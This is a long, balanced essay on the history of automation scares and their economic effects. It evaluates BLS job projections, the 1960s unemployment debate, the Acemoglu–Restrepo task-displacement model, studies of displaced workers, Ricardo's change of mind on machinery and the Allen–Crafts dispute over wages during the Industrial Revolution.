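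Knowledge of an industry could make the Bureau's projections more accurate than continuing a trend, as it did for compositors and typesetters. There were 175,000 of them in 1970, and continuing the trend would have given 199,500 by 1980. The Bureau projected 165,000, which was the actual number. But it overestimated the number of telephone operators by about 181,000, because telephone companies needed fewer operators for their size than it had foreseen. Its careers handbook had told young people to expect slow growth in the occupation, which instead shrank. The largest percentage errors were for the helpers of locomotive engineers, whose numbers the Bureau overestimated by 89%, and psychologists, whom it underestimated by 47%. It also underestimated the number of cashiers by 444,000, at a time when people were talking about a coming "cashless society".

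The Bureau was much worse at predicting decline than growth. Of the 64 occupations, 18 shrank during the 1970s. The Bureau had not expected 12 of these to shrink, and it generally underestimated how fast the other six would. Rosenthal found the same tendency in the projections for 1984 to 1995. Employment moved in the opposite direction from the projection in 96 occupations, and 80 of these lost jobs when the Bureau had expected gains. Rosenthal attributed this to an apparent reluctance to project declines. The Bureau later revised its methods, but for decades its errors tended to reassure the workers who had most reason to worry.

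Outside economists judged the later projections more harshly. Bishop and Carter examined the projections for 1990, which the Bureau published in 1981 after changing its methods. The average error across the major occupational groups was about 13 percentage points, and a simple extrapolation would have halved it. The Bureau projected that the number of machine operators would grow by 14%, but by 1989 it had fallen by 10%. Extrapolation, however, missed the slowdown in clerical hiring that Bishop and Carter attribute to the microcomputer. Businesses had bought only 600,000 microcomputers by 1980, too few to show up in any trend. *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000* (Stekler and Thomas, 2005) found that the Bureau's projections were in most cases about as accurate as a naive extrapolation.

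The Bureau could predict total employment fairly well, largely because it could count the children who would later look for work. It knew much less about which jobs they would find, so its confidence about the total didn't mean that a particular job, such as telephone operator, was safe.

### Did the boom of the 1960s settle the argument?

Many economists considered the argument settled well before 1975. The unemployment rate fell from 5.4% when Congress cut taxes in early 1964 to 3.3% in early 1969. The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress had already called the first part of this fall the "best evidence" that economic growth could outpace automation and the growth of the workforce. Others, including four recent presidents of the American Economic Association, kept citing the fall into the 1970s.

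Killingsworth thought they had made an elementary mistake by assuming that nothing else had changed between 1964 and 1969. His own accounting runs as follows:

| Cause | Points off the unemployment rate by 1969 |
|---|---|
| The Vietnam draft, and young men enrolling as full-time students because of the war | 0.9 |
| Counting people in certain government work and training programmes as employed from 1965, and the growth of those programmes | 0.5 |
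| New definitions of unemployment in 1967 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.6 |

The total fall was 2.1 points, so these causes accounted for about three-quarters of it. Killingsworth concluded that without them, unemployment would not have fallen below about 4.9%. He also pointed out that in the 1930s the government counted people in comparable work programmes as unemployed.

Killingsworth was not neutral. He had argued against the Council of Economic Advisers in 1963, and he presented this accounting fifteen years later in an address as president of the Industrial Relations Research Association, where he argued that he and his allies had been right. Two of the three estimates came from papers he had co-written, and only the smallest came from the Bureau. He called his method for the draft conservative, but it assumes that the men who left the labour force would otherwise have been unemployed or kept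 someone else out of work. That is reasonable in a slump, but in 1969 employers were short of workers and would probably have hired many of them.

The dates are a bigger problem for him. The Council had promised 4% unemployment, and the rate had already fallen to 4.1% by the end of 1965, faster than the Council predicted. The draft had only begun to grow that summer, and the 1967 definitions did not exist yet. Even if we add back the full 0.5 points for the work programmes, which were still expanding, the rate becomes about 4.6%. The tax cut and the ordinary recovery would still account for more than half of the fall needed to get from 5.4% to 4%. The accounting is a much stronger argument against the later claim by some economists that tax cuts alone could bring unemployment close to 3%.

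Killingsworth also noted that defence industries provided about half of the new blue-collar jobs between 1965 and 1968. This is evidence against giving the tax cut all the credit, but it is consistent with the Council's underlying theory, because defence orders raise total spending just as tax cuts do.

His best evidence was that employment of less-educated men fell between 1965 and 1969, during a boom, although the Council had said the groups with the most unemployment would gain the most. The unemployment rate of people with little schooling had fallen sharply in 1965, but employment and unemployment can both fall if some people retire or stop looking for work.

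By 1978 official opinion had moved towards Killingsworth's view. Unemployment was 5.7%, almost the same as in 1963, and the Council's new chairman said that policy had to aim at specific structural problems. Killingsworth reported that even some old supporters of the tax cut now admitted that other things had contributed to its effect. He emphasised that an average of 7 million people were unemployed in the late 1970s, though he granted that such totals did not prove his case. The baby boomers were then reaching working age, and young people are unemployed more often than older ones in any decade.

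Later evidence was more favourable to the Council. Unemployment averaged 4.0% in 2000 and 3.7% in 2019, with no draft in either year, so a modern American economy can get below 4.9% without one. This doesn't show that it could have done so in 1969, because by 2000 workers had far more schooling, which Killingsworth had said the labour market needed.

### The decades after 1975

At first, the pattern that had frightened Congress in the 1950s returned, with unemployment higher in each good year than in the one before: 3.5% in 1969, 4.9% in 1973 and 5.8% in 1979. If the rise had continued, the alarm of 1964 would look early rather than wrong. But the rise stopped in the 1980s, and by 2019 the rate was nearly back to its 1969 level.

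The economy did not run out of work, even with tens of millions more women looking for it. Total employment grew from about 70 million in 1964 to about 161 million in 2024. Much of that is population growth, so a better test is labor force participation, the share of people working or looking for work, among those aged 25 to 54, who are mostly too old for school and too young for retirement. Participation rose from about 45% to about 78% among women in this age group and fell from about 97% to about 89% among men. About two-thirds of all people in the group had jobs in the mid-1960s, and about four-fifths have them now.

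The share of men in this age group who neither have a job nor are looking for one, however, has risen from about one in thirty in the 1960s to about one in nine now. The unemployment rate doesn't count them. Illness, disability benefits, prison records and poor wages have all contributed to the rise, and economists disagree about how much machines did. The rise is still far from the general joblessness that the Triple Revolution group expected.

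Productivity growth also slowed, whereas the alarm had depended on it speeding up. Output per hour outside farming grew by about 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973 and about 1.5% a year over the next two decades. Growth has sped up for only one long stretch since, from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s. The Commission did not foresee the slowdown either; it thought "some moderate acceleration" was possible in the longer run. For most of the past fifty years, the problem with American technology was that it raised output per worker too slowly, so we can learn little from the record about what would have happened if machines had improved as fast as people feared in 1964.

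### Work that had no name in 1940

Manufacturing employment has fallen by about a third since its peak in 1979, and farm work had shrunk long before then. Some of the job growth elsewhere was in old occupations such as nursing and teaching, but a surprising amount was in kinds of work that nobody had listed before.

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 60% of US workers in 2018 were doing work whose job title had appeared since 1940. Americans describe their jobs in their own words on census forms, and clerks look up the descriptions in an index of about 30,000 job titles, which the Census Bureau updates every decade or so. The researchers compared each edition with the one before and removed titles that were only reworded, which let them date the arrival of new kinds of work, such as mental-health counsellor, conference planner and wind turbine technician.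 They had to estimate how many people held the new jobs because the published figures count workers by broad occupation, not by title.

They also compared the text of patents with job descriptions. Inventions that resembled the tasks workers in an occupation already did tended to reduce employment in it, while inventions that improved or extended what the occupation produced tended to bring new job titles and more jobs. Many occupations had plenty of both. Since about 1980, the job-destroying effect of the first kind has become stronger, but the job-creating effect of the second has not.

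The 60% figure does not mean that technology created 60% of jobs. Some new titles come from rising incomes or changing tastes, and others describe work that already existed, since some secretaries surely planned conferences in 1940. The figure also does not mean that displaced workers got the new jobs. Until about 1980, most of the new work was in middle-paid factory and office occupations, which a displaced machine operator might have entered. Since then, it has been mainly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services.

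Still, the finding explains why lists of threatened jobs so often look worse than what follows. In 1966 the Bureau could judge whether a machine might do a compositor's work, but it could not list jobs that did not exist yet, such as wind turbine technician. The finding is also the best answer so far to Leontief's comparison of workers to horses. Horses had few uses, and nobody found new ones when tractors arrived, whereas people have kept finding new uses for each other for eighty years. That record counts against the alarm of 1964, but it doesn't prove that people will always find new uses for each other.

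### Verdicts on the claims of the 1960s

The Triple Revolution group's warning about mass unemployment was wrong on any reasonable reading. The reassurances mostly held up, though the most precise one cannot be judged right or wrong.

| Claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Technology eliminates jobs, not work" (the Commission) | Employment grew with spending, by 1975 and for decades afterwards. | Held |
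| Productivity will not grow substantially faster than 2.8% a year before 1975 (the Commission) | It grew by about 2%. | Held |
| No technology still unknown in 1966 is likely to matter much before 1985 (Bell) | The microcomputer was spreading through offices by then, but it was arguably a smaller version of something already known. | Unresolved |
| 88.7 million people will have jobs in 1975, if unemployment is 3% (the Bureau) | 84.8 million did, but unemployment was 8.5%. | Unresolved |
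| Demand for less-skilled workers will not fall by 1975 (the Bureau) | Operatives, labourers and service workers together rose from 25.8 million to 28.6 million. Their pay is a separate question. | Held |
| If unemployment rises, public policy will be at fault and not technology (the Commission) | Technology was not the main cause in 1975, but oil prices share the blame with policy. | Held in part |
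| A tax cut will bring unemployment down to 4% (the Council) | It was 4.1% within two years, but the war and a new definition had begun to help. | Unresolved |

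## Which workers lost from automation, and did experts foresee it?

By the late 2010s, American men who had not finished high school were earning about 15% less, after inflation, than such men had in 1980. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had correctly projected demand for less-skilled workers, but it had not projected their pay. Economists have since tried to estimate how much of the fall in pay was caused by automation.

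*Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2022) is the most influential recent attempt to identify which workers lost from automation. It begins with a model of how automation can make a country richer but some of its workers poorer.

### How a machine can lower pay while output grows

In the model, production is a long list of tasks. Making a shirt, for example, includes designing it, spinning the fibre, weaving, dyeing, marketing and transport. Firms give each task to whichever worker or machine can do it most cheaply. The wage of a group of workers depends on the economy's total output and the share of tasks the group still performs.

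Some technology only makes people better at tasks they already do, as satellite navigation does for drivers. In the model, this always raises the pay of everyone else, so it cannot easily explain why wages fell. Automation works differently. Once a machine can do a task more cheaply than a worker, the firm pays the machine's owner instead. The labour share, which is the part of income that goes to workers, falls in that industry, and the workers who used to do the task have fewer tasks left to earn a living from. Automation also makes production cheaper, which raises total output and pushes up everybody's pay. In the simplest version of the model, the two effects combine like this:

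Change in a group's wage ≈ growth in output − the group's task displacement

Task displacement is the percentage of a group's tasks, weighted by their importance, that machines have taken over. Nobody can observe tasks directly, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate it from wages and labour shares. For a group g, they add up the following product across every industry i:

E(g,i) × [R(g,i) ÷ R(i)] × A(i)

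- E(g,i) is the share of the group's wages that it earns in industry i.
- R(g,i) is the share of the group's wages in that industry that comes from routine jobs, meaning jobs that follow set procedures.
- R(i) is the same share for all workers in the industry.
- A(i) is the percentage fall in the industry's labour share that automation caused.

The formula assumes that machines can take over only routine tasks and that all groups in an industry lose their routine tasks at the same rate.

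An imaginary country has two industries, car making and health care, and two groups of workers, graduates and non-graduates. Each group earns a total of $100 million a year.

| | Cars | Health care |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in labour share from automation, A(i) | 20% | 5% |
| Routine share of all wages, R(i) | 60% | 20% |
| Non-graduates: share of their wages earned here, E(g,i) | 60% | 40% |
| Non-graduates: routine share of those wages, R(g,i) | 75% | 30% |
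| Graduates: share of their wages earned here, E(g,i) | 20% | 80% |
| Graduates: routine share of those wages, R(g,i) | 15% | 15% |

For non-graduates, cars contribute 0.6 × (75 ÷ 60) × 20%, or 15%, and health care contributes 0.4 × (30 ÷ 20) × 5%, or 3%, so their task displacement is 18%. For graduates, the two industries contribute 1% and 3%, for a total of 4%.

Suppose output grows by 14%, partly because firms have installed so many machines. Graduates' wages then rise by about 10% and non-graduates' wages fall by about 4%. The average wage still rises by 3%, as it did in the town with the typesetting machines.

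A machine that is only slightly cheaper than a worker does the most harm relative to its benefits, because it displaces the worker just as a much better machine would but adds little to output. If machines take over a tenth of the economy's work and do it for 30% less, productivity rises by only about 3%.

### Five hundred groups of workers

To test the model, Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by sex, education, age, race or ethnicity, and whether they were born in the United States. They compared each group's average hourly wage in 1980 with its wage around 2016. They calculated task displacement from the jobs each group held in 1980 and from changes in the labour share of 49 industries after 1987. Their preferred measure counts only the part of those changes predicted by an industry's use of robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery. These three technologies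 accounted for 45% of the differences between industries.

Real wages fell by 12% in the fifth of groups with the most displacement and rose by about 26% in the groups with the least. Displacement accounted for 50 to 70% of the changes in wages between groups, depending on the measure and on what else the economists controlled for. In groups with 10 points more displacement, the share of people with jobs fell by an extra 4.4 points, mostly because people left the labour force.

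As a check, they looked at wages from 1950 to 1980, before most of this automation. Wages had grown strongly in all the groups, typically by about 50%. If the groups that lost out later had already been falling behind, the cause would probably have been something older than the automation.

That result also matters for judging the experts of the 1960s. The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress looked ahead only to 1975, and the fall in pay began after that. It warned about lower wages for people who lost a job and took a worse one, but it did not foresee that young people who had never been displaced would start out on lower pay than their parents had. Killingsworth's "twist" came closer because it concerned everyone with little schooling, though he expected unemployment more than low wages. Leontief probably came closest, by asking how a country would divide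 its income between its workers and the owners of its machines.

The 50 to 70% figure covers only differences between the average wages of groups, and much of the rise in inequality happened inside groups. According to *The failure of automation and skill gaps to explain wage suppression*, from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank with close ties to trade unions, roughly 60% of the increase in wage inequality was among people with the same level of education. The 500 groups are much narrower than education levels, so less of the increase would be inside them, but differences between groups still cannot explain why one 40-year-old graduate earns far more than another in the same group. The model also doesn't account for a good deal of the wage growth among the most educated.

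The comparison between groups also can't show whether automation made anyone poorer in absolute terms, because it leaves out any gain that all groups shared. To estimate that, Acemoglu and Restrepo had to use their full model, which requires assumptions about how much money machines save and how displaced workers compete with others. They estimated that automation cut real wages by 8.8% for men without a high school diploma and by 2.3% for women without one, and raised productivity by only 3.4% in 36 years. These estimates are less certain than the comparison between groups, partly because Acemoglu and Restrepo took a 30% cost saving from studies of industrial robots and applied it to every kind of automation.

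The study compares men aged 26 to 35 in 1980 with men of the same ages around 2016, so it also doesn't follow individuals over time.

### Imports, unions and employers' power

Many economists attribute rising wage inequality to something other than machines. For a long time the leading explanation was that computers made college graduates more valuable and colleges did not produce enough of them. EPI points out that the timing does not fit. Graduates' pay advantage over high school leavers grew by about 1 percentage point a year from 1979 to 2000 and then almost stopped growing, while the gap between high and middle earners widened faster than before.

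Acemoglu and Restrepo also doubt that education explains much of the change in wages between groups. In their data, education and sex alone appear to explain a great deal of it. Once they add task displacement, education explains less than 17%, and graduates' growing advantage over high school leavers disappears in the estimates. But task displacement was heaviest among people without degrees, so the two explanations overlap, and a regression has to divide the shared effect between them.

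They tested other rival explanations in the same way, by adding each one to the analysis and checking whether the effect of displacement shrank. The effect barely changed when they accounted for Chinese imports, falling union membership or large firms' growing power to raise prices. Price markups explained no more than 3% of the wage changes. Moving work abroad, which takes tasks away from workers much as automation does, explained about 12%.

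The test tends to understate the harm from imports, because the calculations already allow for some industries shrinking, which is one of the main ways imports hurt people. It may also understate the effect of weaker unions. It measures whether a group worked in industries where membership fell, but weaker unions, a lower minimum wage and years of high unemployment can hold down pay across the whole country. When Acemoglu and Restrepo let wage growth vary with each group's 1980 earnings, which should capture some of these nationwide effects, the share explained by displacement dropped to about 40%.

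ITIF (2021), a technology think tank that opposes taxes on robots, notes that the wage gaps Acemoglu emphasises began to widen in 1981, just as Ronald Reagan took office and unions weakened. There is good evidence that unions can affect inequality this much. Farber, Herbst and colleagues found in *Unions and Inequality Over the Twentieth Century* that unions explain a significant share of the sharp fall in inequality between the mid-1930s and the late 1940s. This doesn't show how much of the later rise in inequality came from the decline of unions.

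Bivens and Zipperer (2024), in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, also for EPI, make the fullest case that technology harms workers when employers have too much power over them. Productivity grew faster in the late 1990s, yet ordinary workers' wages grew well because unemployment was low. Since 2000, the share of people with only a high school education who have jobs has dropped sharply in the United States but risen in Germany and Britain, which adopted much the same technology. This comparison is hard to reconcile with the view that technology alone determines which workers lose.

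They also argue that large-scale displacement would have forced people to change occupations more often, but the share of jobs that shifted between occupations fell from about 13% per decade between 1940 and 1980 to about 6% per decade since 2000. This argument is weaker because, as Acemoglu and Restrepo point out, a firm can automate tasks without dismissing anybody, by giving people other work or hiring fewer new workers.

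A newer study, *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025), suggests that automation and bargaining power are compatible explanations for workers' losses. Some jobs pay more than the same worker could earn elsewhere, perhaps because of a union contract or a licensing rule. Economists call the extra pay a rent. Firms gain the most from automating these jobs, so they automate them first. In the American data, automation pushed people out of jobs that paid about 35% more than their alternatives. Within the groups most exposed to automation, workers between the 70th and 95th percentiles of their group's pay lost the most.

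On the new estimate, automation explains 52% of the rise in inequality between groups of workers from 1980 to 2016. Lower demand for the displaced workers accounts for 42 percentage points, and their loss of rents, meaning pay above what they could earn elsewhere, accounts for the other 10. Most of the productivity gain also disappears. Replacing a worker who earns rents saves the firm money, but saves the country much less, because the worker moves to less valuable work. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate a net productivity gain of 0.3% to 1.3% over the whole period. The 52% is close to their 2022 result, but it is not independent confirmation, because the same economists extended the same model.

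### What happened to people who lost their jobs

The best-known research on lost earnings follows individual workers after mass layoffs, so it can reveal losses that are not visible in group averages. In 1993 Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan published a study of Pennsylvania workers who had been with one employer for at least six years. Using pay records from 1974 to 1986, they compared those who left drastically shrinking firms with similar workers who kept their jobs. Years later, the displaced workers were still earning about 25% less than they otherwise would have. Even those who found work at similar firms had substantial losses.

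Steven Davis and Till von Wachter estimated in 2011 that men caught in a mass layoff when national unemployment was below 6% lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings over the next two decades, compared with 2.8 years when unemployment was above 8%. Walter Heller and the Council of Economic Advisers were therefore right that strong demand protects displaced workers, but it only halves their losses.

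Firms lay people off for many reasons, including recessions and imports, so these studies measure the harm of losing a long-held job, not how many jobs machines eliminate. The effect of automation is easier to isolate for American telephone operators, because we know which machine replaced them and when. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dial service in 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, kept its operators until 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross found that after a switch, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80%. These jobs made up only about 2% of young women's employment, but so many women passed through them that automation may have removed a first job for 10 to 15% of an age group.

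Later cohorts found other work, as the first section described, but existing telephone operators did worse. A 1933 government survey cited by Feigenbaum and Gross traced 78 displaced operators a year later. The telephone company had rehired 18, and 33 had found work elsewhere, in shops, offices, factories and private switchboards. The other 27, more than a third, had not found a new job. Many of those with jobs had been unemployed for a time and ended up with lower wages. The women who left the workforce tended to be older. Local economies replaced the lost jobs less well where the Depression had weakened demand or manufacturing dominated.

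The closest modern equivalent is research on industrial robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo had earlier compared 722 US local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. They predicted each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and how quickly those industries were buying robots in Europe, so that local troubles in America would not distort the result. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of adults in work by about 0.4 percentage points, and wages by about 0.8%, compared with other areas. After allowing for the benefits of cheaper goods to the rest of the country, they estimated the national effects at about half that size.

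The United States added roughly one robot per thousand workers in those years, so the national effect was modest, though a car-making town could get many times the average. Mishel and Bivens (2017), in *The zombie robot argument lurches on*, argued that the estimated impact was small and that the claim of a national fall in employment was unconvincing because it relied on unrealistic assumptions. The local comparison is better supported than the national figure. The American results may not hold elsewhere. In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that robots reduced manufacturing jobs but that growth in service jobs offset the loss. Firms mostly kept their existing workers and hired fewer young ones.

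### Cotton, coal and the northern cities

President Johnson's *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker* (1964) proposed the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, partly to ensure that progress did not "impose too great a hardship on individual workers". By the time the Commission published its report, some workers had already suffered such hardship, and the Commission identified them in its introduction.

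It described how mechanical cotton pickers, harvesters and farm chemicals had pushed Black families out of the rural South. They reached the cities just as slow growth was making jobs scarce and factories needed fewer people for the semiskilled jobs they might have taken. In early 1966, factories still had 700,000 fewer production and maintenance jobs than at the end of the Korean War.

Machines picked less than a tenth of American cotton in 1950 and nearly all of it by 1970. But it is hard to tell how far machines pushed labourers out, because better wages in the cities were also drawing them away and giving planters a reason to buy machines. Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev estimated in 1986 that those wages explained more than three-quarters of the decline in hand picking. On that estimate, many labourers left for better-paid work. Those who stayed until machines replaced them had little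 to fall back on, since unemployment insurance did not cover most farm workers until 1978.

In 1975 nonwhite unemployment was about 14%, or 1.6 times the national rate. Even the Commission's more hopeful forecast had been two and a half times the national rate. The result was better than forecast partly because Black workers moved quickly into better jobs after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. But many men had also stopped working or looking for work, so they weren't counted as unemployed. In 1960 about 83% of both white and nonwhite men were working or looking for work. By 1975 the figure was about 79% for white men and 71% for Black men. Automation was one cause, along with discrimination, poor schools and the movement of factories to the suburbs, and nobody has convincingly separated their effects.

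The Commission's other example was coal, where employment fell by 46% between 1947 and 1954. It called Appalachia "evidence of our failure to cope with it". Machines caused only part of those job losses, since output also fell by more than a third as railways and households switched to oil and gas. The effect of machines is clearer over a longer period. In 2008 American mines produced about 70% more coal than in 1947, with less than a fifth of the miners. Some of that change came from the opening of huge surface mines in Wyoming, which didn't help miners in West Virginia.

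Congress passed a development act for Appalachia in March 1965, nearly a year before the Commission published its report, and set aside $840 million of the first $1.1 billion for highways. The region's poverty rate fell from 31% in 1960 to about 15% in 1990, closing most of the gap with the national rate, though it stayed much higher in the central coalfields. The displaced cotton workers had no programme of their own close to this size.

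### What became of the Commission's proposals

According to an article carried by the history site Bunk, the government "ultimately shelved" the Commission's proposals. That is fair for the package as a whole, but Congress later adopted several of the ideas, usually in a smaller form and often for other reasons.

| Proposal | What followed |
|---|---|
| Government jobs for people whom employers pass over, starting with 500,000 | Congress began funding public jobs in 1971. They peaked at about 750,000 in 1978, and Congress ended them in the early 1980s. |
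| A minimum income for families | Congress rejected a general plan. It created one for people who are old, blind or disabled in 1972, and a tax credit for low-paid parents in 1975. |
| Free public education for two years after high school | It never became a national right, but Congress created grants for poorer students in 1972. |
| A national computer system to match people with jobs | The Labor Department began supporting local computerised "job banks" in 1968. |
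| Federal control of state employment offices | The states still run them. |
| Permanent help for families who move away from declining areas | Only small or specialised schemes followed. |

The income floor came closest to changing the country. Newspapers made the Commission's request for a study sound like a firm plan. The Associated Press story in NZ Press Association's *Guaranteed Incomes Plan In U.S* described a guarantee of $3,000 a year for every family, at a cost of $2 billion to $20 billion. President Nixon proposed a much lower floor in 1969, $1,600 for a family of four with no other income. The House passed versions of his plan twice, but the Senate did not. By then Nixon himself had turned against the idea, according to Jacobin's *Nixon’s Basic Income Plan* (2016).

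None of these laws gave special help to workers replaced by machines. But from 1962, workers who lost their jobs to imports could apply for retraining, extra income support and money to move house, though few qualified until Congress loosened the rules in 1974. A typesetter replaced by a computer usually got only ordinary unemployment insurance, which in most states ran out after six months.

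## How did expert reassurances in other automation scares turn out?

The economists of the 1960s were right that there would be enough jobs, but they said little about the fall in pay that followed. They may have been lucky, since they spoke during an unusually strong boom. Economists also offered reassurances about machines in Britain around 1820 and in the United States in the 1980s and 2010s.

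### Ricardo changes his mind

In 1800, handloom weavers who worked at home earned good money because new spinning machines had made yarn cheap and plentiful. Their pay then collapsed as factories began to install power looms, and their protests peaked in 1818 and 1819. David Ricardo, the most influential economist of the day, entered Parliament in 1819 and told the House of Commons that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labor" (Acemoglu and Johnson 2024, *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*).

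Two years later, Ricardo retracted this view in "On Machinery", a new chapter of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He wrote that the workers' fear of machines was "not founded on prejudice and error". He had believed that if a machine put stocking makers out of work, their employer would still have the money that used to pay them and would use it to hire people for other work. He now thought that money could be tied up in the machine instead.

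His example is a capitalist with £20,000. Buildings and tools account for £7,000, and the other £13,000 pays the workers for a year. They produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year the capitalist has half the workers build a machine instead. He ends that year with a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 of goods. After consuming his usual £2,000, he has £5,500 left for wages. His capital is still worth £20,000 and still earns £2,000 a year, so he is no worse off, but he can pay fewer than half as many workers as before.

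Ricardo claimed only that this could happen. He admitted that inventions usually arrive gradually and that investors tend to pay for machines from new savings rather than from the money for wages. He expected the savings that machines made possible to restore the demand for labour eventually, and he opposed discouraging machinery because capital would then go abroad. In another of his examples, a farmer replaces fifty men with horses and feeds the horses on what the men used to eat, which is nearly the reverse of Leontief's 1966 parable.

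Ricardo's reversal dismayed John Ramsay McCulloch, an economist he had converted to the optimistic view. McCulloch had just written in the *Edinburgh Review* that "no improvement of machinery can possibly diminish the demand for labour". In a letter to Ricardo in June 1821, he argued that nobody would build a machine unless it made goods cheaper, and that buyers would then have more to spend on other things, which would make up for the lost wages. He also complained that people would stop trusting economics if its leading figure defended an opinion one day and gave it up the next. If Ricardo was right, he added, "the laws against the Luddites", workers who smashed machines, "are a disgrace to the Statute book". Concern for their field's reputation is probably a common reason for experts to keep reassuring people, but it is a poor one.

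Other economists were divided. Thomas Mortimer had thought machines could put people out of work permanently, according to the LSE review. In *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), Senior treated the harm described in Ricardo's chapter as an exception. He held that machinery could lower general wages only if building it took workers away from making the things workers buy, or if the machine used up more of those things than it produced.

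### Weavers and spinners

A handloom weaver earned about 240 pence a week in 1806, 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830. According to evidence given to Parliament in 1835, a weaver's weekly pay bought an average of 281 pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat around 1800, and 103 pounds by the early 1820s.

Acemoglu and Johnson attribute this mainly to the power loom, but the dates don't fit very well. Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813 and about 14,000 in 1820. By then most of the fall in pay had happened, and 240,000 people still wove by hand. Early power looms were also hardly faster than handlooms. Because the trade was easy to learn, the number of handloom weavers grew by 56,000 between 1806 and 1820, and this crowding must explain part of the early decline in pay. The power loom explains much better why pay never recovered and why only about 43,000 handloom weavers were left by 1850.

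Ricardo's early optimism probably came from cotton spinning, where machines displaced workers in the 1770s and the weaving boom absorbed many of them. Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* (2026), thinks this outcome was not typical. He estimates that hand spinning employed about 8% of the British population around 1770, or some 700,000 people, nearly all of them women. Factories had taken over all of this work by the 1830s. In an 1834 royal commission survey, 34% of the 1,563 parishes that replied reported little or irregular work for women, and 14% reported none. Almost all the places that can be compared with a survey from around 1770 had work for women then.

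Britain kept no unemployment statistics, and its population had roughly doubled in the meantime, so machines may not explain the whole shortage. Still, this is the best evidence against the LSE reviewers' conclusion that the Industrial Revolution left few people idle for long. Historians had mostly overlooked these workers because women's work left fewer records than men's.

Ricardo's 1819 reassurance *held in part*. Employment grew with the population, but the demand for hand spinners collapsed, and many seem not to have found other regular work. McCulloch's claim is *unresolved*, because he did not say whether he meant workers as a whole or every large group of them.

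### The dispute over Engels' pause

Even workers whose trades survived may have gained little from the machines. Allen (2009) calculated in *Engels' pause* that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%.

Allen's explanation resembles Ricardo's point about savings. The new technology made capital more valuable, so the rate of profit rose from about 10% to more than 20%. Most saving came out of profits and rents, so owners took decades to accumulate enough capital to match the new technology. Wages rose as fast as output only after that. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Ricardo, Malthus and Marx had all expected wages to stay flat as capitalism developed. Their prediction was badly wrong, and it began to fail at about the time Engels published his book.

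Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, makes the main case against Allen. He first corrects the growth in output per worker to 39%. His larger objection concerns prices. Economists can compare wages with the prices of what workers buy, which shows how well they live, or with the prices of what the country produces, which shows how much of its income they receive. British factories were producing ever cheaper cloth, much of it for export, while workers spent most of their money on food. Wages therefore rose faster against the price of output than against the cost of living. Crafts calculates labour's share of national income like this:

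Labour's share = wage, adjusted for the price of output ÷ output per worker

From 1800 to 1840, the wage adjusted for the price of output rose by 34%, and output per worker rose by 26%. If labour's share was 55.8% in 1800, it was about 59% in 1840 (55.8 × 1.34 ÷ 1.26). Allen had adjusted wages for the cost of living instead, because nobody had yet published good annual figures for the price of output.

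| Labour's share of national income | 1800 | 1820 | 1840 | 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen | 55.8% | 48.3% | 49.0% | 44.4% |
| Crafts | 55.8% | 59.0% | 59.2% | 60.2% |

Allen had still found a fall in labour's share without adjusting for prices, from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841, but he used an older series for national income. He later used contemporary tables of incomes by class to estimate labour's share at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846. So Crafts is probably right that workers as a whole did not lose income to the factory owners. The share going to profits grew, but at the expense of landlords.

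The period was still not a good one for workers. On Crafts's own figures, the average worker's pay in 1820 bought only 12% more than in 1770. But the population was growing so fast that, based on earlier patterns, real wages should have fallen by about 25%. Machines may have helped to prevent that fall, though cotton handloom weavers in 1820 would not have noticed any benefit.

### Computers in the office

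When American offices began to use computers in the mid-1950s, some experts predicted that the machines would displace large numbers of clerical workers. *Technological change and employment* (1987) reports that clerical employment instead kept growing for the next three decades. It rose from about 10 million in 1960 to more than 18 million in 1980, partly because computers made it cheap to produce reports that nobody would have paid for before.

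By 1982 unemployment was above 10%, and microcomputers were arriving. Leontief returned to the subject in *Scientific American* and elsewhere, less tentatively than in 1966. "It is a simple fact that fewer people will be needed", he wrote in 1983, in a passage quoted on the economist Timothy Taylor's blog, Conversable Economist. He thought past experience was no longer a reliable guide because computers were taking over mental as well as physical work.

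Leontief sounded an alarm in his journalism, but his formal research was more cautious and closer to a reassurance. In *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers* (1986), he and Duchin used an input-output model, a large table of what each industry buys from every other and how many workers of each kind it needs. They changed the entries to allow for computers and robots, then calculated how many workers the economy would need in 2000. With rapid automation, producing the same goods would take about 20 million (12%) fewer workers than with the old technology. But they expected the economy to produce more, and concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the transition went smoothly.

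The book also included forecasts for particular kinds of work. We can compare these only roughly with the official figures for 2000, because the government regrouped occupations in 1983.

| Share of all workers | 1978 | Forecast for 2000, with rapid automation | Actual, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical workers | 17.8% | 11.4% | 13.8% |
| Managers | 9.5% | 7.2% | 14.6% |
| Professional and technical workers | 15.6% | nearly 20% | 18.8% |

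Leontief and Duchin correctly predicted the direction of change for two of three groups, but were wrong about managers. They expected computers to do much of managers' work, but companies hired more managers and probably also gave the title to more people.

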